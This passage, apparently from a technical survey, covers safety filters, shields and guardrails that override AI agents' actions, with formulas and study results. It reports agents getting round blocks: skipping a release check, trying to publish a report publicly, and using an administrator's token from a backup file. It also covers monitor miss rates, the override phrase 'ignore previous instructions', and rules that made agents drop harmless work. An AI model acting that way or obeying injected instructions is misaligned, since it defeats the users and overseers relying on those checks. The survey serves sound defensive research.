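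Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that plain safety filters have the same problem. These filters add unwanted resting points only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where the correction exactly cancels the motion the agent's action would have caused. In a system with two state variables and a bounded unsafe region, the number of these points is odd, so there is always at least one. If there is only one, a small disturbance is enough to free the system from it. In some systems, however, every choice of controller leaves a resting point that traps the system.

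Mestres and colleagues also found filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit. Adjusting the filter can prevent some of this behaviour, but changing the rate constant α doesn't remove the resting points. Their location depends on how the filter weights the components of the action when it measures distance.

### Blind spots between checks

The barrier condition assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. Real overseers check at intervals, and the action stays the same in between. In the robot-on-a-track example, a velocity of 1 is acceptable at position 8, but if the next check is three seconds later, the robot will be at 11. With this rate constant, the robot stays within the limit only if the checks are at most two seconds apart.

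Frequent checks don't always help. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations…*, describe states in which the filter stops working altogether. Their example is a model of a drone with the barrier function

h = 1 − 1.31 · position² − 4 · speed²

The action changes the speed. When the speed is zero, a small change in it barely affects its square, so h changes at the same rate whatever the agent does. The barrier condition then permits every action, including very large ones. In simulation, the drone left the safe set even though the filter checked it every millisecond.

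Brunke and colleagues propose three remedies. The first adds a term to the objective that pulls the executed action towards a safe backup policy, more strongly as the action's influence on h fades. The second shifts or rotates the safe set so that the blind spots fall where the agent is already safe. The third replaces the curved boundary with several straight ones, each with its own barrier function. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) also uses several barrier functions and calculates how often the filter has to check.

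### When no action passes

If no action is safe, there is no nearest safe action. In theory this never happens to a system that starts in a safe state, but a small error can cause it once projection has used up the safety margin. After the first override in the braking example, the car has no margin left and only full braking is acceptable. If a rounding or measurement error then makes the distance one centimetre too short, even full braking fails the check and the optimisation problem has no solution.

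The overseer needs a rule for when it cannot solve the projection problem. Krasowski and colleagues describe filters that continue with the last safe plan until they can solve the problem again. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem, with limits softened so that it always has a solution. Solving it at each step gradually brings the system back to states where the original filter works.

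### Choosing the distance

The nearest action depends on how the designer measures distance. In the motor example, suppose an engineer records the second motor's speed in units half as large. Its proposed speed becomes 8 instead of 4, though the physical speed is the same. In the old units, projection now slows the first motor from 3 to 0.5 and the second from 4 to 2.75, instead of slowing both to 2. Both results are equally safe for the power supply, but the change of units leaves the first motor running at a quarter of the speed it would otherwise have had.

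Designers can weight each component of an action by how much a change to it matters, but somebody has to choose the weights. Some actions have no useful distance between them, as Krasowski and colleagues point out for choices from a list. Two commands that differ by one letter can delete different folders, so a barrier function for text has to measure something other than spelling.

### Learned filters

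Finding a barrier function is often hard, especially when obstacles move. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial barrier function. Ames and colleagues report that this worked for cruise control and lane keeping. For robots with dozens of joints, researchers increasingly train neural networks instead.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one network to estimate the worst harm that will follow from an action if the robot then acts as safely as possible. They train a second network to correct the agent's proposals. It minimises

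‖ã − a‖² + λ · max(0, predicted harm + δ)

where δ is a safety margin and λ is a large weight. If the proposal is acceptable, the best correction is zero. If only some actions are acceptable, the network aims for the nearest one. If none are, the second term dominates, and the network looks for the least harmful action without switching to a separate fallback. The agent trains with this filter in place and receives only the task reward.

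The tests of FAITH used a simulated 29-joint humanoid robot that had to stay out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. In one task the robot walked, and in the other it was pushed first. FAITH was compared with barrier filters that used a simplified model of the robot to correct its walking speed, with four values of α.

| Method | Safe when walking | Return when walking | Safe after a push | Return after a push |
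|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% | 116 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.4% | 116 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% | 117 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.8% | 2,373 | 60.1% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

When walking, FAITH was as safe as the strictest barrier filters and kept 97% of the unfiltered return, compared with 86% to 90% for those filters. After a push, it was safer than the best barrier filter by about one percentage point, which could be chance in 4,096 trials, and its return was much lower. FAITH had learned to let the robot fall away from the protected area when the robot couldn't keep its balance. In the trials where every method failed, its robot intruded 0.153 metres on average, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 for the barrier filters.

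The barrier filters corrected an agent that had trained without them, so part of FAITH's advantage may come from training the agent and the filter together. In a separate simulated-car task, adding FAITH's filter only after training reduced the return from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the correcting network with a direct search, which sampled 1,025 actions and took the acceptable one closest to the proposal. In the car task, the search was 18 times slower than the network and safe in only 96.9% of runs. The unsafe runs may have occurred because the nearest acceptable action tends to lie at the edge of what the harm estimate allows, where a small error matters most.

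FAITH has no formal safety guarantee because its harm estimate can be wrong. Its tests on a physical robot were demonstrations without failure counts. Learning a barrier function may bring no benefit where a correct one is available. In a simple braking task whose safe set Zhang and colleagues could calculate exactly, an agent trained with the true barrier function had a return of −219.40, FAITH had −220.64, and the best possible controller had −219.37.

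## Taking the agent's next choice or asking it to choose again

The overseer can also rely on the agent's preferences, by taking the next action on the agent's ranked list or by having the agent sample another action. Unlike projection, this doesn't need a measure of distance between actions.

### Ranked lists

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions, which can contain anywhere from one action to every available action. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action on the list. If every listed action is unsafe, it picks a safe action from outside the list.

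In the earlier lane example, an agent that ranks lanes by value puts the two fast lanes first, but other cars block both. A list of its top two choices therefore contains no safe option, and if the default is to pull over, the car stops on the hard shoulder, which has a value of 0. With a list of three, the car moves one lane to the left, which has a value of 6.

The default also matters for learning, because the convergence guarantee described earlier holds only if the overseer's corrections stay fixed over time. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to draw its defaults from a fixed probability distribution, which can depend on the state and the agent's list.

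Alshiekh and colleagues compared lists of one and three proposed actions in a simulated 15-by-9 grid. A robot had to visit two coloured areas in order without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. Only the agent with a list of three and no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path, while the others settled on worse ones.

The longer list helped in two ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The robot had only four moves, so a list of three included a safe move whenever at least two moves were safe, and the shield rarely used its default. The agent also learned more from each rejection, because a list of three let it update its estimates for up to four actions at once (the three rejected and the one executed), compared with two for a list of one. The tests in other environments didn't compare list lengths.

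Many trained agents can rank every action without extra computation, because their networks already compute a score for each one. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) used these scores to shield game-playing agents that were already trained. Their shield simulates the game five steps ahead and executes the highest-scoring action that begins at least one safe sequence. With 18 possible actions at each step, there can be up to 1.9 million sequences, but the shield first simulates the one the agent would choose and searches for others only if that one is unsafe.

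The shield eliminated violations of the simplest safety rules, such as not letting a gun overheat, without any retraining. But it checked only five steps ahead, too few to catch a bad throw in the bowling game, which misses the pins hundreds of frames later. One agent broke 26 of the 43 rules tested in every run, with or without the shield. If no action passes the check, this shield executes the agent's original choice. That does no extra harm if every action really is unsafe, but if the check has wrongly rejected safe actions, the agent is effectively unshielded.

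### Drawing again

Resampling suits agents that generate actions instead of scoring a list of them. If the check is perfect, resampling gives the same distribution as masking, as the lane example showed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about shields that reject actions until a safe one comes up.

The shield in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) restricts the agent's distribution to the safe actions, which requires identifying all of them. Resampling requires checking only the actions that the agent draws, but it may take many draws to get a safe one. The average number of draws is 1/P, where P is the total probability of the safe actions, so resampling takes about 3.3 draws on average if P is 30% and 100 if P is 1%.

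### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose that a share u of the agent's proposals are unsafe, and that the check passes an unsafe proposal with probability f and blocks a safe one with probability b. On any one draw, the probability that an unsafe action gets through is x, and the probability that a safe one does is y:

x = u · f

y = (1 − u)(1 − b)

The check rejects the draw with probability r = 1 − x − y. If the overseer allows up to N draws before it uses the fallback, an unsafe action can get through on the first draw, on the second after one rejection, and so on:

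P(unsafe action executed) = x(1 + r + … + rᴺ⁻¹) = x(1 − rᴺ)/(1 − r)

Replacing the first x with y gives the probability of executing a safe action that the agent chose. The fallback takes over with probability rᴺ.

For example, suppose 70% of proposals are unsafe, and the check passes 5% of the unsafe ones and blocks 10% of the safe ones. Then x = 0.035, y = 0.27 and r = 0.695.

| Draws allowed | Unsafe action | Safe action chosen by the agent | Fallback |
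|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 27% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 46% | 48% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 59% | 34% |
| 10 | 11.2% | 86% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited | 11.5% | 88.5% | 0% |

The risk more than doubles when the limit is three draws instead of one, although the agent and the check are the same. Among the agent's actions that get through, 11.5% are unsafe whatever the limit. Retries increase the total risk because they replace fallback actions, which this example assumes are safe, with actions from the agent. The retry limit therefore affects safety, even if its designer chose it to save time.

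The limit matters even more with a worse agent. If 99% of proposals were unsafe, the system would execute an unsafe action 5% of the time with a single draw and 85% of the time with unlimited draws. If the check never passes an unsafe action, x is zero and retries only add time. The same applies to ranked lists, where each extra entry gives an imperfect check another chance to pass something unsafe.

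*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a system that has a language model write several answers to a question, then submits one at random from those a checker accepts. More attempts raise the share of correct submissions only up to a ceiling of y/(x + y), which depends on the model and the checker.

### When the draws are not independent

The formula assumes that we can't learn anything about the next draw from earlier rejections in the same state. The percentages in the table also assume that every state is equally difficult, but in practice agents find some states much harder than others.

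Suppose the agent's proposals are unsafe 50% of the time in half of the states and 90% of the time in the other half. The average is still 70%, and the risk of executing an unsafe action with a single draw remains 3.5%. But the risk rises from 7.6% to 8.1% with three draws, and from 11.5% to 19.3% with unlimited draws. This is because most retries happen in the states with the 90% rate, where a larger share of the actions that pass are unsafe.

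Iyengar found that mathematics problems varied widely in difficulty for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. The model was right 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

A proposal that passes after a long run of rejections is therefore more likely to be unsafe than one that passes early. With the error rates in the example, if only one proposal in ten passes in a particular state, about 47% of those that pass are unsafe. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-marked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and they found a higher share of wrong answers on problems that had needed more attempts.

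An agent may also propose the same action every time. If the check always gives that action the same verdict, the risk stays at 3.5% however many retries are allowed. But if the check is a language model whose verdict varies from one call to the next, each retry gives the same unsafe action another chance to pass. The risk would then be 10% with three draws and 70% with unlimited draws. An overseer can prevent this by remembering what it has rejected, although it may mistake a slightly reworded command for a new action.

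Asking several judges doesn't always help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics questions were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges. A majority vote makes the accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers. This happened on the mathematics questions but not on a set of science questions.

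### Setting the retry limit

Suppose that executing one of the agent's safe actions is worth 1 point more than using the fallback, and executing an unsafe one is worth 5 points less. A draw is then worth y − 5x, or 0.095 points on average. If all states are equally difficult, every further draw has the same value, so the overseer should keep retrying as long as time allows. If an unsafe action were more than 7.7 points worse than the fallback, even the first draw would lose points on average, and the overseer should go straight to the fallback.

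With the mixture of easier and harder states, the best limit is in between, at two draws. The first draw is still worth 0.095 points. After one rejection, the state is more likely to be a hard one, and the next draw is worth about 0.04 points. After two rejections, a third draw would lose about 0.01 points on average.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in models that write code. The experiment allowed up to 200 attempts, gave 1 point for a correct program that passed its tests, and subtracted up to 8 points for an incorrect one that passed. Further attempts soon helped less and could even lower the expected score. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and the programs that eventually passed on harder tasks were more likely to be wrong.

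Some systems have no safe fallback when they reach the limit. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots with a neural network that estimated the probability of failure after each action. The system drew 100 actions and executed the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk was above the allowed threshold.

Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates tends to favour actions whose risk the network underestimates. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the network to overestimate risk, which should partly offset this. Their robots failed up to 50% less often during training than robots using earlier methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. But they still had quite a few failures early in training, even when the target was zero, because the network's estimates were not yet accurate.

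### Weighing quality against risk

If the overseer has an estimate of how risky each action is, it can adjust the agent's preferences instead of applying a pass mark. Yang and colleagues multiply the probability of each action by its chance of being safe and rescale the results:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

In one of their examples, a car's sensors indicate an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating therefore has a 28% chance of being safe. If the agent accelerates half the time and brakes otherwise, and we assume braking is always safe, the formula reduces the probability of accelerating from 50% to 22%. The risk of a crash falls from 36% to 16%, whereas always braking would reduce it to zero.

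Yang and colleagues prove that the adjusted policy is never less safe than the original, according to the overseer's estimates. Using the adjusted policy is equivalent to resampling actions from the original until one passes a check, where each action's probability of passing equals its chance of being safe. The method can also account for risks several steps ahead, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that specifying them exactly may be cumbersome.

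Rajendran, Arnez and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding for Safe Move Prediction in Chess*, tested several ways of re-ranking an agent's moves. One network learned from 10,000 online games to give each move a confidence score. Another learned to predict blunders from the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A blunder was a move that worsened the position by at least 100 centipawns, the equivalent of one pawn. They compared three rules:

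- Elimination plays the move with the highest confidence among those with an estimated blunder risk of at most 30%. If there are none, it plays the agent's top move anyway.
- The shortlist rule takes the three or five moves with the highest confidence and plays the least risky of them.
- The weighted rule plays the move with the highest value of α · confidence + (1 − α)(1 − risk).

Suppose one move has a confidence of 0.6 and a risk of 0.5, while another has a confidence of 0.3 and a risk of 0.1. Elimination selects the second move. With α = 0.6, the weighted rule scores the moves 0.56 and 0.54 and selects the first. High confidence can therefore outweigh a risk that elimination would rule out. With α = 0.5, the weighted rule selects the second move.

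Each version played 100 games against Stockfish:

| Rule | Blunders | Median loss per move (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's top move | 26.3% | 28.3 |
| Elimination | 24.1% | 24.4 |
| Least risky of three | 24.1% | 26.2 |
| Least risky of five | 25.3% | 34.8 |
| Weighted, α = 0.6 | 24.3% | 43.9 |
| Random move with risk up to 50% | 27.6% | 32.7 |
| Top move after training on Stockfish's corrections | 24.5% | 25.8 |

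The improvement over the agent's top move was small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Training on corrections, with no re-ranking during play, worked about as well as elimination. Elimination did better than picking a random move that passed. This suggests the agent's preferences were useful, although the two rules used different risk limits.

Extending the shortlist from three moves to five made the typical move worse without reducing blunders. With exact risk estimates, the extra options could only have made the chosen move safer. Increasing α in the weighted rule made the typical move stronger but caused more blunders. Even the best rule blundered on almost a quarter of its moves, so an overseer of this kind can't guarantee safety.

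### When the next choice has the same fault

The agent's second choice is a good substitute if the problem is specific to its first choice. If a car is about to overtake on a side that is blocked, it may be able to pass on the other side. But if the agent has misjudged the situation, its other choices are likely to rest on the same mistake. A chess player who hasn't noticed an attack on the queen probably won't respond to it with their second choice of move either. If the agent's goal is the problem, its next choice may be another way to do the same harm, such as a different command that deletes the same folder.

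A proposal from a different agent may not solve this. Iyengar compared how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from another company, solved each math problem. The correlation between their solve rates was 0.80, so the two models mostly struggled with the same problems.

A safe second choice can still be poor for the task. In the car-following experiment described earlier, Brorholt and colleagues also had the shield choose the safe action that the agent valued most. The driving penalty was 11,493, compared with 11,371 for a random safe action, and the shield intervened 7.8% more often. The agent had learned its values without the shield, so they did not account for the shield blocking some of its later actions. An agent that trains with the shield can learn more realistic values. A language model agent can also use a written explanation of the rejection when it proposes another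 action.

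## Overriding the actions of language model agents

The overseer of a language model agent is often called a guardrail. It checks each tool call, such as a shell command or a request to send an email, after the model writes it and before a separate program runs it.

A careful check takes time, so Claude Code's auto mode skips it for calls that only read or search files, and for edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A classifier checks most other calls in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about the calls the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

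The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

### Four responses to a rejected call

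In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. A guardrail could respond in four ways, which roughly match the four override designs:

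- It can halt the task or make the agent refuse. This is a fallback policy whose only action is to do nothing.
- It can restrict the agent's tools in advance, for example by giving the agent a login that can't delete anything on the server. This is masking.
- It can rewrite the command so that it deletes only the local branches. This is the closest equivalent of projection.
- It can return a reason, such as "the user didn't mention the server", and let the agent propose something else. This is resampling, except that the agent has new information when it chooses again.

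Masking works well for whole tools but badly for a shell, because one permitted program can often run any other. According to Anthropic, 43% of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule permitting every command that starts with a programming language such as Python. Such a rule is nearly the same as permitting everything, so auto mode ignores it.

### The distance between two tool calls

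To rewrite a call with the smallest possible change, a guardrail needs a measure of how different two calls are. Comparing their text doesn't work, because the same text can have very different effects. Uploading code with the command "git push" is routine if the destination is private, but it can be a leak if the destination is public. Very different texts can also have the same effect. An agent can delete a folder with a short command or by writing and running a long script.

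Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to judge what a call will do. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program. The classifier also receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work. This information helps the classifier decide whether to block a call, but it doesn't provide a distance.

A guardrail could instead compare the meanings of two calls, using a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers. But "delete the test database" and "delete the production database" would probably get very similar lists. The guardrail could also compare outcomes, for instance by counting the files that would differ. It would then have to predict those outcomes, and someone would still have to decide how much a temporary file matters relative to a customer database.

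Even when a tool call's arguments are numbers, the nearest safe call may be useless. Suppose an agent tries to pay an £800 invoice but its spending limit is £500. The nearest permitted payment is £500, which would leave the invoice partly paid and may cause more trouble than paying nothing.

Projection makes more sense when a language model controls a machine. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes filters that use control barrier functions to change a model's commands only as much as safety requires before they reach a physical system.

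### Barrier functions for text

Researchers have also applied barrier functions to the text itself. In 2024 Miyaoka and Inoue proposed CBF-LLM, which filters a language model's output as the model writes it. The method needs a score h for the text so far, which a second model supplies and which is positive as long as the text is acceptable. A step-by-step version of the barrier condition is

h(after the next token) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

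with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the score is 0.8, the next token must leave a score of at least 0.4. The filter rules out tokens that would lower the score further, so in practice it is a mask that tightens as the text approaches the limit.

In this example, the score could fall from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on without breaking the rule. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* that such text can come arbitrarily close to the limit, where a small error in the score would matter. Their filter keeps the text at least a fixed distance from the limit. They prove this under certain conditions on the model and the classifier, and test the filter in simulations on a small language model.

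*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the barrier condition to a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes while processing text. A small correction is easy to define for such lists. A trained classifier marks out the safe region, and the method nudges the hidden state back whenever it approaches the region's edge too quickly.

These methods can keep a model from writing something toxic, but the danger with an agent is usually in what its tool calls do. A command that deletes a company's backups contains no offensive words, so it would pass a toxicity filter.

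### Recovering instead of refusing

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) define failure by outcomes. They point out that refusing is also an action. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail blocks its next command, the car may crash because nothing is steering it.

Their guardrail is a safety filter that relies on a learned safety value, like the ones described earlier for robots. The designer supplies a margin that measures how far the world is from failure. For a shopping agent, it could be the amount by which the user's bank balance exceeds their monthly living costs. The safety value of a state z is the smallest future margin under the safest possible behaviour:

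V(z) = max over policies ( min over time of the margin )

Suppose the balance is £1,500, living costs are £1,000, and the agent wants to sign a contract that costs £300 today and £300 next month. The first payment would leave £1,200, so a one-step-ahead check would allow the contract. The second would leave £900. If no other money comes in and the contract can't be cancelled, the smallest margin over living costs is −£100, so the guardrail should step in before the agent signs.

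Pandya and colleagues estimate these values by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because nobody can calculate them exactly for a language model agent. The same training produces the fallback policy, a language model that writes a safe action to replace the rejected one. They tested the guardrail in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, where the model advises a human driver. They report that it kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance, and that one trained guardrail could protect several different agents.

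Because this is a fallback design, the replacement action may ignore what the agent was trying to do. The design also requires a simulator and a measurable definition of failure. Those exist for a car or a bank balance, but simulating everything a coding agent might affect is much harder.

### Explaining the rejection and asking again

Most guardrails still only allow or block an action, but some recent ones return an explanation and let the agent revise its proposal. The 2026 experiments on this approach tested agents whose training had already finished. Such an agent can change its next proposal because it reads the explanation, but its parameters stay the same. The experiments therefore measured how well existing models recover during a task, but not what a model would learn from being overridden throughout its training.

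*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested a computer-use agent on 45 ordinary tasks in which a convenient shortcut would cause damage. In one, the agent had to clear the user's YouTube history without deleting the other history in the browser. When the guardrail blocked an action, it returned the reason, and the agent proposed a new action from the same state. The task ended after two failed retries.

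| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after two retries | – | 2 |

The guardrail turned one harmful run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The type of outcome didn't change in the other 42 tasks. The main problem was probably that the guardrail didn't identify harmful actions reliably, and an explanation can't help if the guardrail doesn't flag the action. In a separate test on single actions, the same guardrail model scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but no model scored above 0.48 on actions taken from these risky tasks.

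Guardrails seem to do better at correcting ordinary mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 580 scenarios in areas such as email and customer service. Its guardrail checks for missing arguments, pointless tool calls and skipped steps, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. It allows two retries, then blocks the tool call for good and alerts a person.

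With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrail fixed 30 of the 151 scenarios that had failed without it and caused failures in 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. Across six models, it raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points, and it outperformed written safety instructions for every model. However, Naik and colleagues used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run the guardrail and grade the results, so the grading may have missed some of the same errors as the guardrail.

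### Saving the harmless part of a task

Sometimes only part of a task is dangerous. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in text that the agent will read. A user might ask for a summary of some invoices, one of which contains the sentence "forward all of these to the following address". Refusing the whole task stops the attack, but the user doesn't get the summary.

In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail to give one of three verdicts: proceed, update or refuse. "Update" means the agent should drop the harmful part and continue with the rest. The agent can revise each plan up to three times. The researchers tested four agents with attacks placed either in the user's request or in a tool's output. The table averages the results for both kinds of attack.

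| Guardrail | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Same model before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Trained guardrail | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

Both guardrails could request revisions in the same way, so the chance to revise wasn't enough by itself to save the user's task. The untrained model tended to treat a partly harmful task as entirely harmful. Training taught the guardrail to separate the harmful part from the rest, but it also let nearly twice as many attacks through. The attacks were quite crude, using phrases like "ignore previous instructions", and an attacker who knew about the guardrail might do better.

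Long exchanges between the guardrail and the agent were rare. In 93% of the cases where the guardrail requested an update, it approved or refused the next proposal. Only 2.5% reached the limit.

Agents can also lose harmless work when nothing blocks them. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) gave a coding agent written rules derived from past failures. The rules don't intercept any calls, so they resemble a mask that the agent is free to ignore. Each of the 100 test tasks included a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent had to handle the trap properly and finish the rest of the work. It attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

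The rules reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69% to 27% and raised the share of fully successful runs from 22% to 35%. Reviewers found that, in the 300 runs with the rules, the rules prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 and caused the agent to leave harmless work unfinished in 55. Both happened in 29 runs. Dai and Wang attribute the 55 cases mainly to agents abandoning feasible work once a rule applied, although they didn't count the causes separately. The reviewers could also see which runs had the rules.

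### Does the chance to revise add anything?

A fair test of feedback would keep the check the same and change only what happens after a rejection. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) came close to this in *RAIL Guard*, which tests their own product. They ran 400 scenarios, in areas such as banking and system administration, with four models under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Runs with an unsafe tool call |
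|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% |
| Check on the agent's written reply | 8.1% |
| Check on each tool call | 7.7% |
| Check on each tool call, with a chance to revise | 7.1% |

Checking tool calls made a statistically significant difference compared with no guardrail. Also letting the agents revise prevented about ten more unsafe runs out of 1,600, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agents made only 31 revisions, so feedback had little opportunity to help.

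The main benefit of feedback should be that agents finish more of their tasks. Verma and colleagues report completion rates of 70% to 71% in one place and 34% to 38% in another, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, the rate hardly varied between conditions, so the experiment provides no evidence that revising led to more completed tasks than simply blocking.

None of the 31 revisions replaced one unsafe call with another. That is encouraging, because an agent's next choice can have the same fault as its first. But with so few revisions, a true rate of up to about 9% would also fit the data.

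### Rewriting compared with revising

Verma and colleagues also compared rewriting with feedback, but for written answers instead of tool calls. They took 426 answers that had scored below their threshold for qualities such as safety, privacy and reliability, and tried three remedies, each with up to three attempts. A separate model rated how useful the results were on a scale from 1 to 5. The original answers had averaged 4.70.

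| Remedy | Answers that then passed | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A second, safety-trained model rewrites the answer | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Rewriting was by far the most reliable way to pass the guardrail, but it made the answers much less useful and changed their meaning more, as measured by semantic similarity. The second model's answers unsurprisingly passed, since it had instructions to satisfy every quality the guardrail scores. A more careful rewriter might have kept more of the original. When a tool call is rewritten, the agent may also not know about the change and continue as if its own command had run.

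### What coding agents do after a denial

When Claude Code's classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the denial in place of the tool's output, along with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A session ends if it reaches the limit of three denials in a row or twenty in total and nobody is there to take over, as in an automated job.

False blocks do much less harm when the agent can continue after them. If 0.4% of harmless checked calls are blocked and the errors are independent, a session with 500 such calls has an 87% chance of at least one false block. If every block ended the session, most long sessions would fail needlessly. According to Anthropic, an agent that can continue usually has to retry once after a false block.

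The limits also affect how strict the check can be. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would use up the twenty denials after about 5,000 calls. With the first stage alone, the rate is 8.5%, and they would do so after about 235. A designer who wanted the first stage's lower miss rate would have to accept many more interruptions or raise the limit, which would also give a misbehaving agent more attempts.

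Agents sometimes respond to an obstacle by trying something no safer. Anthropic describes one that failed a check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skips the check. In another case, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website, but a classifier blocked the attempt. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, one agent tried a destructive request with several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. An automatic gate denied the attempt seven times, and the agent then reported what had happened. A guardrail that judged each of these attempts separately might eventually have let one through.

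Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of dangerous calls. In most of these cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the call as approved by the user. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### Approval fatigue

Traditionally, a person approves each call instead. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, compared with 61% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. A high approval rate is expected because most requests are harmless, but it also suggests that people stop reading them.

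To test this, the company hired 1,053 people for a coding study without telling them what it measured. During each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files, but that doesn't explain the drop within a session as easily.

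Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users choose the mode themselves and may use each one for different work.

A person can still be a good fallback if requests are rare. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a page for Anthropic's customers, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a denial. Only repeated denials bring in a person, so the classifier would not have interrupted most sessions there. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that auto mode was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

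### When the guardrail doesn't know the rules

Independent tests of automatic approval have been less favourable. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions.

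These error rates are much higher than Anthropic's, largely because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a project, while the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 actions that broke the rules, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output, so a checker could have applied it only by guessing.

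Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

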